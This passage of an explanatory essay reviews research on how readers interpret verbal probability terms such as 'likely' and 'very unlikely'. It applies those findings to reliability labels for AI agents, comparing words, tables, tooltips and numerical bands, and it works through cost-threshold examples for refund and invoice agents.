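The vendor could correct the shift by redefining the label to match what readers think it means, but no single definition would suit both the manager who reads it as 85% and the one who reads it as 99%. In Ho and colleagues' study, the IPCC's ranges contained about a quarter of the British and Australian participants' best estimates. Ranges redefined to match ordinary American usage contained 40–43%, which is still less than half.

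Disagreement among readers can also shift the average estimate near the ends of the scale. Suppose ten people read a phrase that means 95%. Seven read it correctly, two say 98%, and one says 50%. The median is 95%, but the average is only 91%. Readers can overestimate by at most five points but underestimate by up to 95, so the errors don't cancel out. At the bottom of the scale, the same effect pulls the average up. In the middle, readers can err widely in either direction, so their errors are more likely to cancel out.

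Kucharski's data fit this explanation. The mean is five points below the median for "highly likely", four points above the median for "highly unlikely", and equal to the median for "about even". Kucharski suspects that a few participants misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and his own analysis excludes answers very far from a phrase's average.

But averaging can't explain all regressive reading, because medians can be regressive too. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an earlier experiment with 223 people from the University of Illinois community. Among participants who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median for "very likely" was 86%, just below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, well above the IPCC's maximum of 10%. A few extreme answers could not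 move a median that far. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause either, since each person's answers for a term were stable from one sentence to the next.

The 33% figure may be too high because one of the three "very unlikely" sentences was a double negative (heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent) that may have confused some readers.

Individual readers may also average the values an author might have meant. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance the author meant 95% and a 30% chance the author meant 60% could sensibly answer about 85%. If many people reason like this, the median will also move towards the middle. These experiments did not test that explanation.

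### The exception in the middle

Readers sometimes make the opposite error and take "likely" and "unlikely" as more extreme than defined. Ho and colleagues also studied British intelligence analysts, about 25 for each term. On average, the analysts put "likely" at 74% and "probably" at 79%, although Defence Intelligence's scale defined both as 55–70%. The sample was small, but the answers were fairly close together, with standard deviations of about ten percentage points.

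Whether a reading counts as regressive (too close to 50%) depends on which official band it is compared with. In Kucharski's quiz, the median reading of "likely" was 75%. Judged by the midpoint of each band, that would count as too strong for American intelligence (67.5%), correct for NATO (75%) and regressive for the IPCC (83%).

Readers may be especially prone to interpret "unlikely" as extreme. Kent warned that calling a 30% chance "improbable" or "unlikely" would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive terms such as "likely" were generally closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. In Kucharski's data, the median for "unlikely" is 30 points from 50%, compared with 25 for "likely". There is therefore good evidence that people read terms regressively when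 institutions define them near 0% or 100%, but this evidence doesn't extend to every word on a scale.

### Predictions for agent labels

Applying these results to reliability labels is an inference. Suppose a vendor uses "highly reliable" only for success rates above 95%, and managers read it as the quiz participants read "highly likely". The median manager would expect a 90% success rate. If the agent succeeds 98% of the time, she would expect 1,000 failures in 10,000 refunds when only 200 would occur. If she lets agents work without review only when their failure rate is below 3%, she would pay employees to review work that this agent could safely do alone.

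The lowest label could cause the opposite mistake. If "very unreliable" were defined as a success rate below 10%, a manager might take it to mean 20% or 30% and try the agent on tasks it would almost always fail.

Managers would also disagree with each other. In the quiz, the middle 80% of answers for "highly likely" ran from 75% to 95%. Two managers at the ends of this range would expect failure rates of 25% and 5%. If both had a failure-rate threshold of 10%, only the second would remove the human reviewers.

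The prediction that top labels seem weaker than intended depends on the vendor's bands. In the original refund example, "highly reliable" meant 80–95%, but the manager read it as 99%. Because the band ended at 95%, she could guess too high, as readers could with the British band for "likely". Similarly, if a vendor's lowest grade covers every success rate below 80%, buyers who take "unreliable" to mean 40% could underestimate an agent that succeeds 75% of the time.

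Readers of agent labels may also not drift towards 50%, which is a natural answer for someone who doesn't know how likely a forecast is to come true. A manager used to ordinary software may assume that a product works nearly every time, while one who distrusts sales language may discount any praise from a vendor. Experience could correct either of them, because a shop that counts its failed refunds will soon have its own failure rate.

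The prediction that deployers will disagree about what a label means has stronger support than the prediction that their typical estimate will differ from the vendor's band. Physicians, people who do statistical work, intelligence officials and the public all vary widely within their groups in the numbers they give for likelihood words, whereas the direction of the average error changes with the word and the scale. Researchers could test both predictions by showing deployers a label without its band and asking how many of 1,000 tasks they expect the agent to fail. If the median answer matched the vendor's band, there would be no average error to correct. Disagreement would matter little if nearly all the answers fell on the same side of the deployers' decision thresholds.

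## How context and phrasing change the reading

People in these surveys assigned different numbers to the same word, but one person's number for a word can also change with the sentence. A buyer who knows what "usually succeeds" means for a refund agent may read it as a different success rate for an agent that pays invoices.

### How common the event is

In the 1980s, US National Weather Service forecasters had to describe a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain as a "chance" of rain, and a 60% or 70% probability as "likely" (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995, *A review of human linguistic probability processing*).

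In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) gave professional forecasters statements about medicine. On average, the forecasters took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken to mean 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. They read the same word as a higher probability when the event had a higher base rate, meaning it was more common to begin with.

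Wallsten and Budescu conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated". The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the Weather Service had defined "chance" only for rain, and forecasters may well follow that definition when they forecast rain. Even so, a vendor who defines a label for one kind of agent should not assume that buyers will apply the same definition to another kind.

In a second experiment, students read pairs of forecasts on similar subjects that differed in how probable the event was beforehand, as judged by a separate group. The base rate strongly affected neutral terms such as "possible" and high terms such as "usually". It had much less effect on low terms such as "rarely". The students seemed to take some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. If *m* is the number a reader gives the word by itself, *b* is the base rate and *w* is the weight on the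 word, a simple version is:

$$\text{reading} = w\,m + (1-w)\,b$$

Suppose a manager takes "usually succeeds" to mean 80%, then averages that with the success rate she already expects for the task. If she thinks agents succeed at sorting emails 95% of the time, she will read the label on an email sorter as 87.5%. If she thinks they settle disputed purchases correctly 60% of the time, she will read the same label on an agent for disputes as 70%.

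A vendor's test results already reflect how hard the task is, so a manager who adjusts a label based on them for difficulty counts it twice, though the same adjustment is sensible when interpreting a vague remark. If the students' pattern carries over to agents, managers' interpretations of "rarely fails" should vary less between tasks than their interpretations of "usually succeeds".

Even giving a number may not entirely prevent context from changing how people read a probability. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. People who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to choose terms such as "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was Honolulu preferred "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group later remembered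 a higher number.

### How serious the event is

Serious medical conditions are generally less common than mild ones (a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot is rarer than a sprained ankle), which makes it hard to separate the effects of severity and base rate on how people interpret a probability phrase. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using the same phrase about conditions such as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. They concluded that severity and base rate both mattered, and that neither could explain some other strong effects of context.

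Later accounts of the severity result differ. Wallsten and Budescu report that, on average, people gave higher numbers for more severe conditions. Patt and Schrag report that once people had learned that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

Harris and Corner (2011) kept the event the same and changed its consequences. People read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They gave the phrase a higher probability if the rise would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island. They may have estimated higher because underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

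Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, propose instead that listeners expect speakers to soften bad news. They asked 810 French adults to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, that they would "possibly" go deaf. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched the doctor's meaning. The best-matching value averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

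Participants also said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or being tactful. Sixty per cent thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both, the difference in probability disappeared, and their estimates were 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

This fits the tact explanation well, but it doesn't show which judgement came first. Some participants may have decided that deafness was probable and then concluded that the doctor was being kind. Tact also explains Harris and Corner's result less well, since a general statement about sea level isn't like a doctor giving a patient personal bad news.

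Vendors have a motive to soften bad news about their products. If buyers reason as these patients did, they could take a warning that an agent "may possibly" pay the wrong supplier as an understatement and expect more wrong payments than the tests found.

### Choosing a word and reading it

An event's severity can also affect the writer's choice of word. In a study of 152 science students at Boston University, Patt and Schrag asked half to play a television weather forecaster who believed there was a 10% chance of either a destructive hurricane near Boston or early snow flurries. These students chose one of the seven terms in the IPCC's 2001 scale to describe that chance. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but more students chose stronger terms, such as "medium likelihood" or "likely", for the hurricane.

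The other half played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their most common estimate was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries.

Patt and Schrag argue that these two habits normally cancel out, because speakers exaggerate serious risks and listeners allow for it. A fixed scale stops the exaggeration, but listeners may still allow for it. In their example, a hurricane with a 10% chance of striking would cause $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $1 million. People who understand the chance as 5% expect to lose only $500,000. They may also overestimate a 10% chance of flurries as 15%, but if flurries would cost $10,000, this adds only $500 to the expected loss.

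The viewers' lower estimates for the hurricane conflict with Harris and Corner's finding, even though both experiments used the same phrase. Patt and Schrag did not equalise the base rates, so their viewers may have thought hurricanes were rarer than flurries. The forecasters' answers are stronger evidence because they all started from the same 10% chance.

A vendor is more likely to exaggerate an agent's successes than its dangers, and buyers who are used to this may discount "highly reliable". If a careful vendor then adopts fixed bands for its labels and keeps to them, these buyers could underestimate its agents and pay for reviews they don't need. This is an inference from an experiment about the weather, and it would apply only to buyers who don't know or don't trust the vendor's definitions.

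### What the phrase draws attention to

Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead to different decisions. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) told some people there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would help, and told others this was "quite uncertain." People gave the two phrases similar probabilities, but were more willing to endorse the treatment when the phrase was "some possibility." This is an effect of directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or to its not happening.

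Researchers can measure directionality by asking people to complete a sentence. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) gave 301 UK residents a flood forecast that ended in "because". Participants completed it with either a reason for a flood (the area is close to the river) or a reason against one (it is far from the river). After "it is unlikely", 91% chose the reason against a flood, compared with 21% after "there is a small possibility". Yet the average probabilities were similar, at 19% for "unlikely" and 15% for "a small possibility".

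Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier study using a computer game, in which people were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". The effect on concern is less consistent. In one of the 2025 experiments, with 802 people, wording made no clear difference to concern about climate change, but in another, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

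Wording can affect decisions partly because people hear advice in it. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 Canadians and Americans to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a share. In some versions, the adviser said a substantial rise was "unlikely" or had "about a 20% chance", and the participant didn't invest. When the share went up, participants found the adviser who had given the number more credible, but when it went down, they preferred the adviser who had said "unlikely". There was no such difference between "likely" and "about a 70% chance".

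Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance" is less clear as advice. In their second experiment, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. They suggest that experts should keep forecasts separate from advice. A reliability label could easily mix the two, because a buyer may read "highly reliable" as a recommendation to let the agent work alone. The vendor cannot judge whether to recommend this without knowing how much the agent's mistakes would harm the buyer.

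"Usually succeeds" and "sometimes fails" could both describe an agent with an 85% success rate. These experiments suggest that "usually succeeds" would make a manager think of reasons for success, such as the agent checking every order number, while "sometimes fails" would make her think of reasons for failure, such as customers leaving the number out. She might be more willing to remove the human reviewer after reading "usually succeeds", even if she estimated the same success rate from both labels.

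Buyers may give "likely" a different probability in "likely to succeed" than in "likely to fail," even if the vendor means the same probability by both. Wallsten and Budescu describe a study by Mullet and Rivet of 24 French expressions used in predictions about a child's test. On average, people gave an expression a higher probability when it described passing than when it described failing.

Like the verb, the adverb affects how deployers read a label. A vendor could honestly say that an agent with a 5% failure rate "occasionally fails" or "rarely fails". "Occasionally" draws attention to the failures, while "rarely" probably draws it to their absence.

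### Negative wording

Negative terms may also produce more disagreement. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the Illinois experiment, in which readers placed "very unlikely" closer to 50% than they did "very likely". Readers without a numerical guide put "very likely" at 81% on average and "very unlikely" at 35%, which is equivalent to a 65% chance of the event not happening.

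Estimates for "very unlikely" also varied more. Some of this is to be expected, because estimates have more room to vary near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Smithson and colleagues therefore used a model that separates the average, $\mu$, from the precision, $\phi$, which measures how tightly the answers cluster for a given average:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\phi+1}$$

If precision were equal, an average of 65% would give almost 50% more variance than an average of 81%. But precision was also lower for "very unlikely", so people disagreed more than the difference in averages could explain.

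Smithson and colleagues acknowledge that double negatives may have caused much of this. Participants also did better than these figures suggest on the one pair of sentences that made the same forecast in positive and negative form. A consistent reader's two estimates would add up to 100%, and the median total was within ten points of that. The evidence against ordinary negative labels such as "unlikely to fail" is therefore modest, but vendors have good reason to avoid double negatives such as "unlikely not to complete the task".

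Negative terms can also affect what people think of the evidence. Across eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich and colleagues found that people often took "unlikely" as a sign that scientists disagreed. In one experiment, 802 people estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with an IPCC statement about global warming of 3°C.

| Wording of the statement | Average estimate of scientists who would agree |
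|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people commonly use negative phrases to contradict someone who sounds too confident. The effect of wording was weak or absent when the forecast was for more warming than participants expected, and there was no clear effect on perceived agreement about winter rainfall in the UK.

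Juanchich and colleagues showed people a graph of projected sea-level rise and asked them to complete a statement with an amount. Of those whose statement used "unlikely", 61% chose an amount outside the projected range, compared with 23% for "a small possibility". If a vendor writes that overpayments are "unlikely", a manager might similarly assume that none occurred in testing. "There is a small chance of an overpayment" would better describe an agent that overpaid one customer in 500.

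### What the reader already believes

Smithson and colleagues note that people in the Illinois experiment who were convinced of climate change tended to give higher numbers to statements about climate events and their consequences. In a later survey, the researchers who ran the experiment also found that interpretations varied with people's political ideology and views on climate change.

These are correlations, so they can't show that the beliefs caused the readings. Something similar could still happen with AI. A manager who is enthusiastic about AI might think the vendor means 95% by "usually succeeds", while a colleague who distrusts AI might think it means 70%. Each would then take the label as support for what they already thought.

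A manager who distrusts AI may understand a label and still not believe it. To distinguish disbelief from misunderstanding, an experiment would need to ask managers what success rate they think the vendor means, and then what rate they expect. A clearer definition could correct a misunderstanding, but a manager who doubts the vendor's honesty needs independent evidence.

### "Rarely fails" on two agents

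Suppose a company buys one agent to draft and send emails and another to pay invoices. Each fails on 2% of its tasks and is labeled "rarely fails". The company can let them work unattended or have an employee check everything they do. For simplicity, assume the employee catches every mistake.

| | Emails | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a mistake | $5 | $300 |
| Cost of checking one task | $1 | $3 |
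| Decision threshold | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | 3 ÷ 300 = 1% |
| Cost of mistakes in 10,000 unattended tasks | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of checking 10,000 tasks | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The company should check the invoices and let the email agent work alone. But the manager sees only the labels. She thinks AI often writes poor emails and payment software almost never makes mistakes, so she reads "rarely fails" as a 5% failure rate for emails and 0.5% for invoices. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox's results suggest the difference might be smaller in practice, because base rates affect "rarely" less than they affect words for higher probabilities.

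Her estimate for emails is more than double the true rate, but this does no harm because any estimate below 20% leads to the same choice. Her estimate for invoices is only 1.5 percentage points too low, but it falls below the 1% threshold, so she lets the agent pay invoices unattended. Over 10,000 invoices, the company loses $30,000 more than it would have spent on checking.

The severity of a wrong payment could have the opposite effect. If she pictures a large sum going to a fraudster, or suspects the vendor of playing down the problem, she might read "rarely" as 4% and keep the checks. That would be the right decision, although her estimate would be twice the true rate. The experiments don't show whether severity or the base rate would influence her more. If the vendor had written "occasionally fails", she might have asked which payments go wrong before letting the agent work alone.

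## Whether numbers beside the words correct the reading

The manager who let an agent pay invoices unattended had read only that it "rarely fails". If the vendor had added "2% of invoices", she could have compared that figure with her 1% threshold and kept the checks. A vendor can put such numbers in a separate table that defines all its labels, or in brackets after each label. It can also drop the label and print only the numerical band. Researchers have compared these formats using forecasts about the climate and foreign affairs. They measured agreement, which is how closely the number a reader assigns to a word matches the word's defined band.

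### Climate forecasts

Budescu and colleagues divided the 223 people in the Illinois experiment into four groups and asked them all to estimate the probabilities expressed in the same 13 sentences. A control group of 65 received no definitions. Another 67 saw the IPCC's table of definitions first and could return to it by clicking a button. The remaining 91 formed two groups, which saw a numerical band beside the term in every sentence. One group saw the IPCC's own band, and the other saw a narrower band inside it, five points wide for "very likely".

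The table helped only slightly. Participants gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest values they considered plausible. For the four main terms, that range fell entirely within the IPCC's band 6% of the time without definitions and 14% of the time with the table.

Putting the numerical bands in the sentences worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's band from 53% to 41%. The median for "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%. But 17% is still above the IPCC's maximum of 10%, which participants could see in the sentence they were reading. The double negatives in some sentences may partly explain this.

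The comparison between formats is imperfect because the researchers split the first 79 participants between the two groups whose sentences had no numbers, and only then began using all four groups.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarises two later surveys by the same team. In a nationally representative American survey, an average of 21% of a person's best estimates fell within the IPCC's bands when no definitions were given, 19% when there was a table of definitions, and 30% when the bands were in the text. In the 24-country survey, the figures were 27% with a link to the table and 40% with the bands in the text. Participants given the link opened the table only about one time in eight.

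### Intelligence forecasts

Readers may find the IPCC's nested ranges confusing, so Wintle and colleagues repeated the comparison with the US intelligence community's scale, ICD 203, whose bands aren't nested.

They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each one, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probabilities they thought the authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four formats:

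- the word alone
- the word with a link to the full table of definitions
- the word with a tooltip, a small box that showed the band when the reader moved the mouse over the word
- the word with its band in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)"

On average, participants' ranges overlapped the official bands by 32% with the word alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the tooltip and 66% with brackets.

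The table and the tooltip did so little partly because many people didn't use them. Only 47% of those with the link opened the table, and they opened it for an average of two of the eight questions. In a pilot, four of 12 people noticed the tooltip. The researchers then added instructions about it, but only 46% of participants in the main experiment reported using it.

Among people who used these aids at least once, overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip, still far below the 66% for brackets. These figures may overstate how much the aids help, since people who choose to look up a definition are probably more careful than people who don't. The participants also had little to do except interpret the words, so a buyer comparing several vendors' websites would probably open a table of definitions less often than they did.

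About 18% of best estimates still fell outside the band printed in brackets next to the word, and participants continued to read "likely" and "unlikely" as more extreme than ICD 203 defines them. How a vendor writes the band may also matter. Wintle and colleagues cite research by Harris and others in which readings were less regressive when a range had both ends, such as 66–100%, than when it had only one, such as ">66%". By analogy, "95–100%" may work better than "above 95%" beside a top reliability label.

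### Two scores for the same answer

An overlap of 66% does not mean that 66% of readers understood the word. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official band by the whole span that the two cover together. If the reader's range runs from $L_r$ to $U_r$ and the band from $L_b$ to $U_b$, the score is:

$$\frac{\min(U_r,U_b)-\max(L_r,L_b)}{\max(U_r,U_b)-\min(L_r,L_b)}$$

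For example, a reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while ICD 203 defines it as 5–20%. The ranges share 10 percentage points (5% to 15%) and together cover 19 (1% to 20%), so the score is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%. If the ranges don't meet, the score is negative.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, object that this formula penalises precise readers. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80%, but scores only 60%. An analyst who writes "likely" means that the probability is somewhere in the band, so a narrower reading doesn't contradict the analyst. Mandel and Irwin instead calculate how much of the reader's own range lies inside the band:

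$$\frac{\text{overlap}}{U_r-L_r}$$

The reader who answered 1–15% now scores 10 ÷ 14, or 71%, and the one who answered 60–75% scores 100%.

Mandel and Irwin applied their measure to the same data. They also left out answers in which the lowest value exceeded the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had kept those answers and reordered the values. The scores rose for every format, but brackets still scored well above the others.

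| Format | Overlap ÷ combined span | Overlap ÷ reader's range | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Word with linked table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Word with tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Word with band in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The first and last columns are Wintle and colleagues' figures, and the middle column is the reanalysis.

Mandel and Irwin's measure is fairer to readers, but it can miss an error that matters to a deployer. Suppose a manager sees "highly reliable (80–95%)" and assumes the agent's success rate is 93–95%. Her reading is compatible with the definition but more precise than it justifies, so she scores 100% on their measure and 13% on Wintle and colleagues'. If the agent actually succeeds 81% of the time, it will fail on 19% of tasks when she expected 5–7%.

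### The band without the word

If a numerical band in brackets corrects much of the misreading, the word in front of it may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this in a separate experiment on NATO's scale with 1,202 people, who read a forecast containing a word, a word with its band, or only the band. Agreement was as high with the band alone as with the band and word together, and lower with the word alone.

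The participants, all from Canada or the United States, first saw the NATO scale. They then read about a humanitarian crisis in which an analyst forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in other versions, that half would die. The analyst described this outcome as "likely", as "likely (namely, there is a 60% - 90% chance)", or only as having a 60–90% chance. Other participants saw the equivalent descriptions for "unlikely", which NATO defines as 10–40%.

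The people who saw only a word had just looked at the scale, yet their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost identical, at about 50%. Looking at the scale again just before answering improved their agreement, but it was still worse than in the groups with numbers. Removing the numbers from the scale itself made little difference to these readers' best estimates. A scale that people have read and put away therefore seems to have little influence on how they interpret the words, even if they read it recently.

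About 11% of the people who saw only a word answered 50% with almost no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. The researchers suspect that some people don't translate likelihood words into numbers at all. The forecast was also about "half" of the civilians, so some participants may have reported that proportion instead of a probability, especially if they had no other number in front of them. These answers don't fully explain why agreement was better in the groups with numbers, because it was still better when the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%.

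The experiment tested two moderate words in one scenario, so it doesn't show that words at the top of a scale, where vendors want their agents rated, are equally dispensable. But its result puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep the word for clarity. "Highly reliable" may also sound like a recommendation even with a numerical band beside it.

Mandel and Irwin warn that when a numerical band appears beside a word, readers may mistake the word's definition for an estimate about the case at hand. If an analyst writes that an attack is "likely [55–80%]", the band only explains how the agency uses "likely". The analyst's own estimate might be 75–85%, which falls partly under "likely" and partly under "very likely".

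The vendor of the refund agent would have the same difficulty. The agent's test results suggest a true success rate of 89–94%, but a buyer who reads "highly reliable (80–95%)" could easily think that the tests had only narrowed the rate to 80–95%.

Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors could narrow the band in brackets when they had enough evidence. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, for example, an author could write "Likely (65%–75%)". The Illinois experiment suggests that readers would notice the narrower band. Readers who saw narrow bands gave a range of about 11 points for "very likely", compared with 23 points for those who saw the IPCC's band, and their best estimates were no less consistent with the IPCC's scale.

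Under this system, the vendor could write "highly reliable (89–94%)". But the system doesn't work when the plausible range crosses a cut point between labels. If the vendor had tested only 50 requests, the range would be about 81–97%, and with a cut point at 95%, no single label would cover it. The vendor could still print the range without a label.

### The case for words

Dhami notes that people may find words more natural than numbers for describing uncertainty, but readers tend to prefer numbers. Erev and Cohen called this mismatch the "preference paradox" in 1990. Graphics are not clearly better than words. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) found that analysts were more sensitive to differences in probability when they saw words than when they saw lines of varying thickness, though words had no such advantage over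 darkness.

Even writers who have an official scale may not use it. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article by a former American analyst, says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the author wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework. The author thinks that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that analysts prefer "likely" because it is more effective than a percentage. This objection is reasonable for forecasts that rest on judgement, but a vendor that has counted an agent's successes does not need to guess the rate.

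A vague word can also signal weak evidence, such as when nobody has measured the probability. Budescu and colleagues argue that a message should be as precise as the evidence behind it. An experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* supports the idea that readers notice the signal. Participants' average uncertainty rating for a message about a present statistic was 4.5 when it expressed uncertainty in words and 3.7 when it used numbers. The numerical version was rated no more uncertain than a message in the control group.

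A vendor that has run only a small test might therefore need words to make buyers notice the uncertainty. "We tested only 50 requests" would be more useful than "fairly reliable" because it explains why the success rate is uncertain. A buyer who reads "fairly reliable" can't tell whether the agent is mediocre or has had little testing.

Microsoft's current design guidance for AI systems recommends describing performance in words when the stakes are low, when users need to understand that the system might make mistakes, when users aren't interested in precise performance figures, or when no such figures are available. It advises designers to ask AI specialists how well the system performs, then use more certain language for a system that performs well and less certain language for one that may make mistakes. The guidance also lists drawbacks. Overly certain language can inflate expectations,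 users may not notice uncertain language, and some language is so ambiguous that it becomes meaningless.

The shop's manager needs to understand that the refund agent makes mistakes, but she would learn this more clearly from a failure rate than from a cautious word. Microsoft's other conditions don't apply here, because the agent's mistakes cost money and the vendor has a failure rate, which she wants to compare with her threshold. The guidance better supports using a word when the stakes are low, such as for an agent that suggests titles for internal memos.

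A more serious objection to numbers is false precision. A figure such as 70% can look like the result of a calculation when it is only a hunch. One way to test this objection is to round forecasters' numbers into the categories that words express and see whether they become less accurate. Zeckhauser (2017) and his co-authors did this with 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding consistently made them less accurate, even with the categories then recommended to intelligence analysts.

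The objection is weaker still for a measured success rate. If the shop's manager knows only that the agent is in the 80–95% band, she might reasonably take the midpoint, 87.5%, and expect 1,250 failures in 10,000 refunds. If she knew the test result was 92%, she would expect 800. Reporting 92.37% would be falsely precise after 500 tests, but the vendor can avoid this by rounding to 92% and giving the plausible range.

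### Percentages in American and Canadian intelligence

The US Defense Intelligence Agency began a trial of adding numbers to its judgements in 1976, partly because senior Pentagon officials were tired of vague phrases such as "it is believed". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how analysts added a percentage for the probability that a judgement was correct, and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources.

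At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers of one of its products for their opinion. Most of the 128 who replied favoured the percentages. Many of these readers believed the numbers increased their confidence in the agency's judgement. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July 1976, the agency dropped the letters and began attaching percentages to all major judgements in that product. It continued until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years.

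Only 17% of the readers replied, and those who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. None of the 97 producers and consumers of intelligence interviewed for an April 1977 study mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. Some of the agency's own analysts worried about false precision. Marchio thinks the departure of the officials who had promoted the practice was an important reason it ended. One of the analysts also blamed insufficient training and the failure to track whether judgements proved correct. The trial therefore shows that some readers welcomed numbers, but leaves open whether the numbers improved their decisions.

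The Canadian evidence is mostly about writers rather than readers. Alan Barnes, who directed a group of government intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa, asked them to record a number in tenths for each likelihood term, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely". Dhami recounts that they were reluctant because they found the numbers hard to work out, feared implying false precision, and worried that managers would use the numbers to score their performance. Sellers of AI agents may like vague labels for a similar reason, since vague labels make an agent's performance harder to score. Barnes reported that the analysts got used to the numbers and that the practice drew more attention to their probability judgements.

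Wintle and colleagues present this as evidence that organisations can overcome resistance to numbers in the text. But the psychologist David Mandel, who studied the group's forecasts with Barnes, writes in Policy Options that the final reports left the numbers out. The analysts' customers saw only words, so the Canadian experience can't show how readers respond to numbers.

Because the analysts' numbers were recorded, Mandel and Barnes could check about 1,500 forecasts against what later happened. Events occurred about as often as the numbers implied, though the analysts were slightly underconfident. This is further evidence against the charge of false precision, since the numbers were informative even though the analysts had no test results to count.

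### The refund agent's label in each format

If the vendor of the refund agent defines "highly reliable" as a success rate of 80–95%, the label could take four forms. The last column is an inference that assumes managers would read reliability labels the way Wintle and colleagues' participants read intelligence forecasts.

| Format | Label | Managers out of 100 whose best estimate would fall inside the band |
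|---|---|---|
| Word alone | Highly reliable | 59 |
| Word with separate table | Highly reliable (see our rating scale) | 64 |
| Word with band | Highly reliable (settles 80–95% of requests correctly) | 82 |
| Band alone | Settles 80–95% of requests correctly | probably about the same as with the word |

The vendor could also report the test result: "Settled 92% of 500 test requests correctly; the true rate is probably 89–94%." A buyer couldn't mistake this range for the definition of a label. If the vendor wants to keep "highly reliable" so that buyers can compare many agents quickly, it can put that label before the sentence and define the label's band only in its rating scale.

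The results above measure how well people recover a definition, but a manager can do that perfectly and still not know whether to let the agent work alone. For the shop's manager, the "80–95%" band would be enough, because every failure rate in it (5–20%) is above her 3% threshold. At another shop, where mistakes are cheaper to correct, the threshold might be 12%, and the manager couldn't tell from the band whether the agent meets it. She could decide from the test result, because a success rate of 89–94% means a failure rate of 6–11%, which is below her threshold.

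## Choosing the categories and cut points to fit a decision

The refund agent's vendor put its cut points at success rates of 80% and 95%, which are also cut points on the American intelligence scale. Nothing about refunds required those numbers. The vendor could instead have set them by asking customers what the words mean to them, or by working out the success rates at which a customer's best choice changes. The two methods can produce very different bands.

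### Cut points that follow readers' usage

Ho and colleagues derived probability bands for the IPCC's words from the answers of about 340 Americans in the 24-country survey. The respondents had seen four terms on their own, without a surrounding sentence, and had given the lowest, best and highest probability they associated with each.

The peak-value method uses only the best estimates. The researchers counted how many people gave each number for each term, then put the cut point where the counts for two neighbouring terms cross. Suppose a vendor asks managers what success rate they associate with "reliable" and with "highly reliable". If 20 managers answer 85% for "reliable" and eight do for "highly reliable", 85% belongs in the "reliable" band. If five answer 95% for "reliable" and 30 for "highly reliable", 95% belongs in the "highly reliable" band. The cut point lies between 85% and 95%,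 where the two counts are equal.

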